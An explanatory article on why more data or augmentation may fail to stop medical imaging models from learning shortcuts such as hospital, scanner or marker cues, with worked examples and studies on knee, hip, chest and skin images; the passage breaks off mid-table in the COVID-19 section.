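# Why more training data and data augmentation may not remove spurious correlations from medical imaging models

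## How image models learn shortcuts, and what more data or augmentation could change

A medical imaging model takes a picture, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a photographed slide of tissue, and returns a diagnosis or the probability of one. Nearly all current models are neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values that developers tune on images for which doctors have already recorded a diagnosis. These models often do well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training images and worse on patients from elsewhere. One reason is that a network can pick up on things that accompanied the disease in the training images but were not part of it, such as the make of the scanner, a marker the radiographer placed on the film, or a tube that a doctor had already put in the patient's chest.

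Developers usually respond to shortcuts by collecting more images, preferably more varied ones, or by altering the images they have (rotating, recolouring, blurring or masking them) to remove the misleading detail. Both remedies work in some cases and fail in others, and much of the difference can be predicted from how training works.

### What training rewards

To train a classifier, a developer needs N images x with labels y (say 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none) and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label. The training procedure then nudges the network's adjustable values, written θ, towards the setting that makes the average loss as small as possible:

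$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The training loss has no term for why a model gives an answer. If an image feature helps predict the label, using it lowers the average loss, whether the feature is a shadow in the lung or the typeface of the hospital's date stamp.

In machine learning, a *confounder* usually means any property of the image, the patient or the care setting that is correlated with the diagnosis in the data but is not a sign of the disease. (Causal statistics uses the word only for a common cause of two things, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends that everyone do the same.) A *spurious correlation* is the link between a confounder and the diagnosis, which holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A *shortcut* is a confounder that a model uses to make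 predictions. A dataset can therefore contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses.

Possible shortcuts come from many sources. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists the hospital where a chest X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgical ink marks on skin, chest drains, the letters that mark left and right, and cues that no human reader can see. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) adds imbalanced patient demographics and hospital-specific practices. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes keeping track of every shortcut as impractical.

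*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known general account of the problem, describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its toy experiment, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, and when the researchers put the objects elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. New test pictures from the original source could not have exposed this, because all three rules classify them correctly.

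Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network learned location rather than shape because location was easier to learn. The usual classification loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation methods also tend to favour simple functions. The network's design matters too, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds a different cause. The true sign may be noisier than the confounder, which makes the confounder the better predictor in that dataset. This case is more awkward because a network that uses the confounder is doing what it was trained to do.

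### Two hospitals and one sign of disease

Take two equally large hospitals, A and B. At A, 80% of the patients who come for a scan have the disease; at B, 20% do. The disease has one true sign in the image, which is right 75% of the time at both hospitals: three quarters of diseased patients show it, and three quarters of healthy patients don't. Each image also gives away its hospital, through a date stamp, say. With 1,000 patients from each hospital, the numbers come out like this:

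| Hospital | Sign | Diseased | Healthy | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| A | absent | 200 | 150 | 57% |
| B | present | 150 | 200 | 43% |
| B | absent | 50 | 600 | 8% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. At A, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the lungs are 4 to 1. A missing sign divides those odds by three (75 over 25), which leaves 4 to 3, still better than even. At B, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a visible sign multiplies them by three, which gives 3 to 4, still worse than even. The classifier with the fewest errors answers "disease" whenever the probability is above one half, so it answers "disease" for every patient at A and "healthy" for every patient at B, whether or not the sign is visible.

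Predicting from the hospital is right for 1,600 of the 2,000 patients, or 80%, while predicting from the sign would be right for 1,500, or 75%. Minimising average error therefore means choosing the hospital over the sign as the basis for prediction.

Average accuracy doesn't show which patients a model gets wrong. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group, where each group is one combination of diagnosis and confounder. Here there are four groups. The hospital rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it misses every diseased patient at B and wrongly flags every healthy patient at A. The sign is 75% accurate in all four groups. If the two hospitals' prevalences are swapped, perhaps because a specialist clinic moves from A to B, the hospital rule's accuracy drops to 20% and the sign's stays at 75%. If both hospitals end up with the same prevalence, the hospital rule is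 50% accurate. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) gives the same 50% for a similar example, in which a model separates two scanner makers instead of two diagnoses.

Medical papers more often report the *AUROC*, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A model that outputs the probabilities in the table has an AUROC of 0.88 on the two hospitals pooled. Its AUROC is 0.75 within either hospital alone, where every patient has the same date stamp. When the hospitals swap prevalences, its pooled AUROC falls to 0.28, far below guessing. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in real data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they got an AUROC of 0.861 on chest X-rays from two hospital systems by sorting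 them by hospital alone, without using the images.

A developer who sets aside a random fifth of the images for testing will see none of this, because the test images carry the same link and the hospital rule scores 80% again. An *external test*, on images from a hospital or dataset not used in training, can expose the shortcut, but only if the link is different there. At a third hospital with A's date stamp and A's kind of patients, the rule would still score 80% and the test would miss the shortcut.

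The best yes-or-no classifier follows the hospital here because the hospital predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and the sign only 75%. If the sign were right 85% of the time, the best classifier would follow the sign at both hospitals, even after any swap. The hospital would still affect the predicted probabilities. A patient without the sign would be given a 41% chance of disease at A and a 4% chance at B.

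### More images, more hospitals, or chosen images

If the developer collects two million images from A and B instead of two thousand, every proportion in the table stays the same. The best rule also stays the same, with accuracy of 80% on average, 0% in the worst groups and 20% after the swap. If anything, the model becomes more likely to learn the shortcut. Among 100 patients from A, about 35 lack the sign, and roughly one time in five the healthy outnumber the diseased in that group by chance, which would push a model towards using the sign. Among 10,000 patients, that practically never happens. Geirhos and colleagues likewise concluded that opportunities for shortcuts in real datasets rarely disappear as the datasets grow, even by orders of magnitude.

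More images from hospitals A and B can help when a network has seen too few examples to learn a subtle sign of disease. Such a network might read the sign correctly 75% of the time, where a better-trained one would manage 90%. The extra images could then make the sign a better predictor than the hospital, which would remove the shortcut's advantage. The two-hospital calculation excludes this possibility by assuming that the sign can't be more than 75% accurate. With a real disease, nobody knows in advance whether more images would improve the sign's accuracy or whether it has already reached its limit.

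Adding hospitals to the training data can change a spurious correlation, but how much depends on where the correlation came from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise because the dataset is a distorted sample of it. Suppose hospitals A and B have different disease rates and happened to buy different brands of scanner. In a dataset with only A and B, brand predicts disease. In a dataset with fifty hospitals, where the choice of scanner is unrelated to how ill the patients are, the correlation between brand and disease shrinks towards zero.

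Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) formalise this with a simple linear model in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. Each source of data, or *environment*, has a fixed link between confounder and diagnosis, and has some attributes that bear on the label and some that don't. The two sets of attributes are independent across all possible environments, but the training data contain only a few environments and so only a few pairings. A model can therefore memorise which irrelevant attribute came with which relevant one. They write that this remains true "even with infinite examples per domain", so for this kind of confounder the relevant sample size is the number of hospitals.

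Other correlations hold at nearly every hospital. If hospitals generally use portable machines to X-ray their sickest patients in bed, each new hospital's data will contain the same correlation, and data from fifty hospitals will only make it look more reliable. Adding a hospital also may not correct the model's behaviour at the old ones. If hospital C, with a prevalence of 50%, is added and the date stamps remain readable, the best rule is to predict from the sign at C but still from the hospital at A and B.

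The remaining option is to choose images so that the correlation disappears. *Balancing* means selecting or weighting training images so that the diagnosis is equally common at every value of a known confounder. A developer could keep all 200 healthy patients and 200 of the 800 diseased ones from A, and all 200 diseased patients and 200 of the 800 healthy ones from B. Prevalence is then 50% at both hospitals, the date stamp carries no information about disease, and the best classifier follows the sign. Its accuracy is 75% in every group and after any swap. Training on these 800 images removes the shortcut, which training on two million unbalanced images could not do. However, this selection lowers average accuracy at A and B as they stand today by five points and discards 1,200 images. To avoid discarding any, the developer can keep every image and count each one from the two small groups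 four times. Collecting new images can also work. For a dataset in which 80% of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the tube that treats it, Kooi suggests adding many normal X-rays with tubes.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested how strengthening or removing a correlation in the training data affected a model's fairness. Their models were trained to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, and the suspected shortcut was the patient's age. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers dropped images to make one training set with a gap of 11.2 years and another with no gap. On each version they trained 125 models that encoded varying amounts of information about age, and checked whether those that encoded more also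 had more unequal error rates across ages. This relation was strong in the set with the wide gap (a rank correlation of 0.67 in size), weak in the original set (0.22), and not statistically significant in the balanced set. Balancing did not lower average performance, with an AUROC of 0.883 compared with 0.882 for the original data. The wide-gap set had the highest AUROC, 0.901, so choosing by average performance would have favored the data that produced the most unfair models. Brown and colleagues stress that age is not purely a confounder, because it can also be a genuine risk factor.

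A developer can balance training data only for features that someone has recorded, and Kooi points out that annotations never cover all the features a model could exploit. Even a complete list would be hard to use, because ten yes-or-no confounders make 1,024 combinations, and each would need both diseased and healthy patients.

### Encoding a confounder and using it

Balancing leaves the date stamp in the image, and a network trained on balanced data may well still represent it internally. Whether that matters depends on the difference between encoding a confounder and using it, which papers on shortcuts sometimes blur. A network first turns an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the image, and a last layer then weighs those numbers to produce a diagnosis. The network *encodes* a confounder if someone can read the confounder from the embedding, but it *uses* the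 confounder only if its diagnoses depend on it.

The common test for whether a network encodes a confounder, such as the patient's sex, is to freeze the network, replace its last layer, and train the new layer to predict the confounder. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) use coloured shapes to explain why a good score does not show that the model uses the confounder for its original task. A colour classifier may rely on two internal features that, weighted differently, also distinguish shapes. The test would then recover shape perfectly, even though shape plays no role in classifying colour. Failure to predict the confounder does suggest that the model is not using it, but success leaves the question open. Glocker and colleagues compare the method to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity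 and unknown specificity.

How easily a patient characteristic can be read from a model's embeddings can differ greatly from how much the model's classifications depend on it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, compared the two using 230,697 chest X-rays and six foundation models, which are large models trained on many images, with embeddings that developers reuse for many tasks. They first measured how well they could read each of 24 patient characteristics from the embeddings. Then they subtracted the part of the embedding that a characteristic predicts linearly, retrained the classifier for each X-ray finding, and measured the drop in its AUROC. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, at an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered classifier AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to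 read, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018.

The drop tracked how strongly the characteristic and the finding were associated in the patient records, as the two-hospital table would suggest. The strength of that association accounted for about half of the variation. The subtraction was incomplete, since a non-linear program could still recover sex from what was left, but five of the characteristics kept the same order when they were removed with a non-linear method.

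Brown and colleagues offer perhaps the cleanest comparison, using models that encoded age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of patient age in models trained on balanced data and by 47% per decade in those trained on data with the wide age gap. So if a model's embedding can still be used to identify the hospital after training on more or better data, that does not necessarily mean the remedy failed. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, calls for stronger evidence before concluding that a model uses a shortcut. This evidence can come from changing the suspected cue while leaving the clinical content alone, breaking the cue's link with the label, or comparing the same tissue under different scanners.

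### When altering the images can work

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of images. For example, a developer rotates an X-ray labelled "pneumonia" by a few degrees and adds the copy to the training set with the same label. The average loss now includes the copies, so a model whose answer changes when the image is rotated has a higher loss. After training on enough copies, the model's answer hardly depends on rotation. Augmentation thus trains a model to be insensitive to a change the developer has chosen.

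Augmentation works against a shortcut if it destroys or randomises the confounder while preserving the sign of disease. Suppose the two hospitals' images differ only in brightness, and the developer gives every training copy a random brightness. The copies then contain nothing that reveals the hospital, so the best rule is to use the sign, which is 75% accurate everywhere. Brightness still reveals the hospital in unaltered images, but the trained model has learned to give it no weight.

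If the date stamp stays in the corner, the best rule is still to read the stamp, however much the developer varies the brightness. An alteration that only partly hides which hospital an image came from can still help. In the example, the model's yes-or-no answers follow the sign instead of the hospital once the hospital can be guessed correctly from the altered image less than about 92% of the time. The model's probabilities, however, still depend partly on the hospital until the image contains no trace of it.

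Augmentation that obscures the sign can make a model worse by creating a shortcut that the original data did not favour. In the version of the example where the sign is right 85% of the time, the best classifier follows the sign. If blurring the training images lowers that figure to 75% but leaves the date stamp legible, the best classifier for those images follows the hospital instead. This is a practical concern with CT scans, because their sharpness depends on the maker's software and on a setting that radiologists choose according to the abnormality they want to see. Kooi describes a nodule detector that performed poorly when sharpness varied, and the remedy was to train on blurred and sharpened copies. This is sensible as long as the blurring doesn't hide small nodules.

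*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) explains in causal terms which features augmentation should change. The ideal experiment would intervene on the source of the data, for instance by scanning the same patient again at another hospital. Developers can rarely do that, so they use augmentation to simulate it. The augmentation should therefore change only features that the disease does not cause, which requires someone to know which features those are.

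Gao and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps. They distinguish three kinds of augmentation. Generic augmentations, such as flips, vary features largely unrelated to an image's source. A second kind aims to randomise everything that differs between sources. Targeted augmentations randomise the misleading differences and keep the useful ones. In one test, models had to spot tumour in patches of lymph-node slides from several hospitals. The hospitals' stains differed in colour, and colour happened to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. Their patients also differed in how advanced their cancer was, which shows in the tissue and helps identify tumour. Randomly shifting only the stain colours raised the best accuracy at hospitals outside the training set from 75.3% to 90.5%.

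That is a large gain, but stain colour is a very easy confounder to correct, because pathologists know about it and software can change it without altering the shape of a cell. The effects of scanner, protocol and hospital are often harder to remove because, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out, these factors can also correlate with disease severity and lesion visibility. Training a model to ignore them may remove a shortcut, real clinical information, or some of both.

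## Knee X-rays that "predict" beer drinking, and how many confounders an image can hold

A knee X-ray has no known sign of whether the patient drinks beer. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a US hospital system, based an experiment on that fact in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024). A model that scores well at detecting a real disease may be using signs of the disease, a shortcut, or both, but one that scores well at predicting beer drinking has to be using something indirect.

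The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project that X-rayed patients at five clinical sites and asked them about their diet. According to Witherspoon's *Beer, beans, and medicine* (2025), the dataset has more than 25,000 images from 4,789 patients. Hill and colleagues trained one ResNet18, a small and widely used convolutional network, to predict which patients avoided beer, and another to predict which avoided refried beans. The AUROC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

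Networks could also learn to identify other things from these knee X-rays, including the year they were taken. The popular science site ZME Science reports accuracies of 98.7% for the patient's sex, 98.2% for the clinical site and 92.1% for race, and says the scanner's manufacturer could be identified too. These figures may be AUROCs, because the site also calls the beer and bean AUROCs "accuracy". In a separate conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres, a difference a model needs if it is to use the centre as a shortcut.

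According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, Hill and colleagues then removed variables such as the scanner's manufacturer and the site, but the models still picked up other subtle patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts to remove these cues as only marginally successful.

Some arithmetic shows why removing one cue may achieve so little. Suppose a network has n independent cues, each of which would give an AUROC of 0.60 alone, and that the scores from each cue follow bell curves of equal width. The best combination of them has

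$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.60)\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Six such cues give 0.73, the same as the beer model. If the developer removes one, the other five still give 0.71, and even with three gone the AUROC is 0.67. Real cues also overlap. If each site has its own make of scanner, deleting the site's label from the corner of the film costs the network nothing, because the scanner still identifies the site.

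NHPR's *Dartmouth study shows AI could be ‘double-edged sword’ in medical research* reports that the network worked out who drank beer from race, sex, city and scanner model. That is probably roughly right, but the evidence shows only that networks could encode these cues. Hill and colleagues caution, in a passage that Health Imaging quotes, that this does not show the beer model used them. Part of the 0.73 may also come from ordinary anatomy rather than artefacts of the scanner or site, because men's knee bones are larger on average than women's, and men and women differ in how much beer they drink.

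### When there is a real disease to find

A network trained to predict beer drinking has nothing better than confounders to use, but one trained to detect a visible injury could use the injury itself and might ignore the confounders. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested this on 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They also had 19 facts about each image. Five described the patient (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 described how the hospital had handled the case, such as the scanner, the radiologist, the date and the waiting time.

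Image models predicted all 19 variables better than chance. They identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 and its manufacturer with 0.98. They predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79) about as well as they predicted the fracture (0.78).

To find out whether the fracture model used these variables, Badgeley and colleagues changed the test images but not the model. They paired each image that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient who was similar in some chosen respects.

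| Images without a fracture matched on | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| age and sex | 0.76 |
| all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last row, the model does no better than chance. An auditor who checked only age and sex would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

However, this model was weak and had little chance of learning what a fracture looks like. Its training set had 572 images with fractures, and the researchers shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels and then summarised it in ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. The researchers repeated the matching test on a stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, trained on Australian emergency patients, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model had about twice as many training images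 and a higher proportion of fractures, and it zoomed in on the hip joint at high resolution. The test was easier to pass because the Australian data had fewer recorded variables to match on. Still, an AUROC of 0.99 after matching is hard to explain without real fracture detection, and it suggests that a clear view of the abnormality can matter more than the number of confounders in the image.

### Kinds of confounder

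Scanners are perhaps the hardest source of confounders to remove from an image. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied four photoacoustic imaging devices, which send laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting ultrasound. The devices were all the same model, yet they differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken sensors. Correcting the patient images for known faults more than halved one measure of how strongly the images depended on the device, but a network could still tell the devices apart with an AUROC of 1.0.

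They then trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. When device and disease were correlated in the training data, the model's AUROC fell as that correlation weakened or reversed in the test data. The AUROC of a model trained on uncorrelated data stayed stable. Breaking the link between device and disease label therefore worked, whereas cleaning the images had not removed the fingerprint.

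Software can add a confounder after the scan. Researchers who study Alzheimer's disease on MRI often "skull-strip" the images, deleting everything except the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, found that this raised accuracy from 71% to 82%. When they also reduced the skull-stripped images to pure black and white, which destroyed the contrast between grey and white matter, accuracy was still 78% to 82%. Maps of the pixels that mattered most highlighted the brain's outline, and the researchers call the model's reliance on it a shortcut. This is debatable, because Alzheimer's shrinks the brain and the outline may carry some information about the disease. The confounder is clearer in public chest X-ray collections. Their publishers shrank the images and adjusted the contrast in different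 ways, which left each collection with its own intensity patterns, according to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The patient's position also matters. Patients who can stand usually have a chest X-ray with the beam entering from the back (PA), and those too ill to stand have one with the beam entering from the front (AP). Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, compared the labels of 112,104 chest X-rays. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high on AP images as on PA images. Some of this is because patients who have AP images are sicker, and some is because the AP view magnifies the heart and can make it look diseased. Yayan did not test a model, but *Distilling Model Failures as Directions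 in Latent Space* (2022) reports that, for some chest findings, AP images tended to be easy for a trained model when the patient was diseased and hard when the patient was healthy.

Staff also put markers on patients' skin, such as the small metal triangle used in mammography to show where someone has felt a lump. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, found triangles on about 8% of images with a non-negative screening result and 1% of normal ones. Their screening model had an AUROC of 0.86 overall and 0.79 on images with triangles. It flagged nearly all normal images with triangles as positive. Skin photographs can include rulers, which *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) studies as an artefact, and pen marks, which *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists among known shortcuts.

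Medical devices can also act as shortcuts, and chest drains are the standard example. But poor performance on images with a device doesn't prove that the device is a shortcut. Schueppert and colleagues' model did even worse on images with breast implants (0.72) than on those with triangles, although implants were about equally common in normal and non-negative images (3% and 2%). A spurious correlation that small could hardly explain the drop. More likely, the implant hides tissue or the model was trained on too few such images.

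Networks can recognise demographic traits that doctors often cannot see in medical images, including a patient's race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* cites earlier work by the same group in which MRI classifiers for Alzheimer's exploited both sex and race.

Referral patterns, such as the priority flag on the hip X-rays, are harder to identify because they reflect what a doctor already suspected. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) grouped patients by how likely each finding looked from their clinical notes. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, a model's AUROC was 0.848 in the quarter of patients whose notes made it look least likely and 0.725 in the quarter whose notes made it look most likely. The model may have relied partly on signs of general illness, which don't help when everyone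 in the group is ill. Or atelectasis may be harder to see in a lung with several other problems.

Finally, the labels can differ by source. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes hospitals whose automatically generated labels differ in quality, so that a classifier learns to connect one hospital's scanner artefacts with that hospital's labelling errors. This is a causal argument rather than a measurement. Yayan raises a possible real case in the chest X-ray collection, where software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and reporting habits may differ between AP and PA images.

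None of these cues is a confounder in every task. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited medical exam questions for such cues and point out that a chest tube may be the finding a question asks about. Someone has to decide which cues are legitimate for each diagnosis, and the same dataset may need a different list for each.

### Counting the groups

The obvious way to deal with a list of confounders is to balance all of them at once. With k yes-or-no confounders and a yes-or-no diagnosis, there are 2^(k+1) groups, and the images run out quickly:

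| Confounders | Groups | Images per group, if 200,000 are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 98 |
| 20 | 2,097,152 | 0.1 |

Ninety-eight images per group might be workable, but real images are never spread evenly across groups. Suppose that each of ten confounders appears in 10% of images, independently of the others. In a dataset of 200,000 images, each combination with exactly four confounders present then has about 11 images, diseased and healthy together. Of the 1,024 possible combinations, 638 have five or more confounders present, and each of these has about one image or none. A developer can give a lone image a very large weight, but the network may then memorise it.

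Twenty confounders is a realistic number. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) uses CheXpert-Plus, a chest X-ray collection with 20 recorded attributes and about 223,000 images. Even if every attribute were yes-or-no, at least 89% of the groups would be empty. Attributes such as age have many more than two values, so an even larger share would be empty.

Balancing each confounder separately needs far fewer images, but it can miss combinations of confounders. For example, two hospitals might each have an old scanner and a new one. Hospital A sends its sickest patients to the new scanner, while Hospital B sends its sickest patients to the old one because it is next to the emergency department.

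| Hospital | Scanner | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | new | 90 | 10 |
| A | old | 10 | 90 |
| B | new | 10 | 90 |
| B | old | 90 | 10 |

Each hospital and each scanner generation has 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients, so neither confounder predicts disease on its own. But a model that recognises the combination of hospital and scanner can classify 90% of patients correctly without using any signs of disease.

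This pattern is plausible and easy for a network to learn, because each combination is a single physical machine. Bender and colleagues found that networks can tell apart two devices of the same model, so a network should be able to learn which two of the four machines serve the sick patients.

Full balance rules this out. If the diagnosis is equally common in every combination of the confounders c₁ to c_k, then

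$$P(y \mid c_1, \dots, c_k) = P(y)$$

and no rule based on those confounders alone can beat guessing. A network may still use the scanner to interpret the sign of disease, for instance by allowing for a machine that makes every image brighter, but that is usually what a developer would want.

Full balance is enough, but developers often need less. In the table above, sick patients at A go to the new scanner and sick patients at B to the old one, while healthy patients do the opposite. If hospital and scanner were equally strongly associated among the sick and the healthy (the same odds ratio), balancing each one separately would also balance their combinations. A combination also does no harm if the network can't detect it, or if the sign of disease is so much clearer that the network never relies on anything else.

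Matching also reduces the need to have images in every group. In the hip study, the 19 variables and fracture status would make more than a million groups even if every variable were yes-or-no, and the study had fewer than 24,000 images. Badgeley and colleagues matched each patient with a fracture to the most similar available patient without one, which largely removed the associations with fracture in a test set of 411 images. The matches were approximate, and the method discarded most of the patients without fractures. That may be acceptable for a test set, but it would leave a very small training set because only 3% of the images showed fractures.

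### Deciding which confounders to worry about

Developers can't balance a dataset on every attribute, so they need a way to choose which ones to balance. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes G-AUDIT, which extends an earlier method for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023). G-AUDIT examines the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model and gives each recorded attribute two scores.

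The first, *utility*, is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

$$MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. The method also corrects for chance agreement. For example, a yes-or-no attribute that matched an evenly split diagnosis 63% of the time would have a utility of about 0.05.

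The second score, *detectability*, measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. The auditor trains a network to predict the attribute, runs it on images held out from training, and computes the mutual information between its predictions and the attribute's true values. If the disease changes how the image looks, a network might recognise the disease and guess the attribute from that, so the auditor trains separate networks on diseased and healthy patients.

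An attribute has to score high on both to be a likely shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
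| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top have nothing to do with the patient. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that they are proxies for the camera or the clinic. The original image height was still detectable even though they had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit. Skin colour is fairly detectable, but using it would not help a model predict malignancy in this dataset. Age is informative about the diagnosis but hard to detect from a close-up of a mole.

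To estimate how much a utility of 0.05 could affect performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial, fully detectable mark to the images and varied how often it agreed with the label. They trained a model on each version and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. With a mark as informative as year, height or width, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a rough worst case, because a real correlation seldom reverses completely from one hospital to another, and a given model may not use the camera at all.

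Because G-AUDIT scores attributes one at a time, it would also miss the spurious correlation in the four-scanner example, where hospital and scanner generation each have a utility of exactly zero. An auditor could add the pair as a new attribute, but with 20 attributes there are 190 pairs and 1,140 triples to check.

Utility is also an average over the whole dataset, so it can be low for a confounder that is rare but powerful. About two thirds of the mammograms with a triangle had a non-negative result, compared with a quarter of all mammograms, and the screening model performed badly on them. Yet the mutual information between the triangle and the result, calculated from Schueppert and colleagues' counts, is only about 0.02 bits, because 97% of the images don't have a triangle.

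The most basic limit is that both scores require a value of A for each image. Without one, an auditor can't calculate the attribute's link to the label or train the network that detects the attribute. The skin-image audit has no row for rulers, although *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* treats rulers as a real artefact in the same ISIC 2019 collection. An unrecorded confounder may still show up through a recorded variable that correlates with it, as the camera apparently did through image height. Badgeley and colleagues mention hundreds of unused fields in their hospital image files, though they considered most of them minor technical details or near-duplicates of the variables they had used.

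Researchers can also label a missing attribute later. The mammogram collection did not record skin markers, implants or pacemakers, and its tag for spot compression, a device that flattens part of the breast for a closer look, missed many cases. Schueppert and colleagues labelled 22,012 images by hand for five kinds of artefact and used them to train a detector, which reached an average AUROC of 0.993. They used the detector to label all 398,458 images. They could then audit those five artefacts, which they had chosen because they already knew to look for them.

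## COVID-19 detectors trained on pooled chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, almost no public collection of chest X-rays held both infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals. Researchers had large collections from before 2020, in which nobody had the disease, and small new collections, mostly of infected patients. They pooled the two and trained networks to tell infected patients from uninfected ones. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* (Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues, 2022) found that early papers commonly reported scores above 95%. It contrasts these scores with a study in which four radiologists caught 55% of cases in the first two days after diagnosis and 79% after day 11.

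DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical detector to find out what it had learned. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 and is still the standard example of shortcut learning from pooled data.

### One source for each diagnosis

Dataset I followed the usual method of pooling X-rays from different sources, combining 112,120 from one US hospital, none showing COVID-19, with 408 from an online repository that had gathered them from scientific publications and websites. According to the preprint's supplement, 312 of those 408 images were COVID-19 cases.

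In the two-hospital example, 80% of patients at one hospital and 20% at the other had the disease. Here the figures are 76% for the online repository and zero for the US hospital, which supplies nearly every uninfected patient. Any feature that distinguishes the two sources, such as lettering on the film or a journal's cropping, therefore predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly. Labeling every repository image "COVID-19" and the rest "no COVID-19" produces 96 errors in 112,528 images, an AUROC of 0.9996. No real sign of the disease can predict the diagnosis as well, because many infected patients have normal X-rays.

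Balancing can't repair such a dataset because it has no infected patients from the US hospital to give extra weight to. DeGrave and colleagues point out that popular methods for training a network to ignore an image's source fail for the same reason. When source and diagnosis coincide, the network can't ignore one without ignoring the other.

Dataset II was meant to be fairer. It combined two collections published by one research team, one with 96,270 negative images from a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and the other with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals in the same region. But the positive and negative images still came from separate collections, and the negative images were taken years before the pandemic.

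DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on new images from both:

| Training data | AUROC on the same dataset | AUROC on the other dataset |
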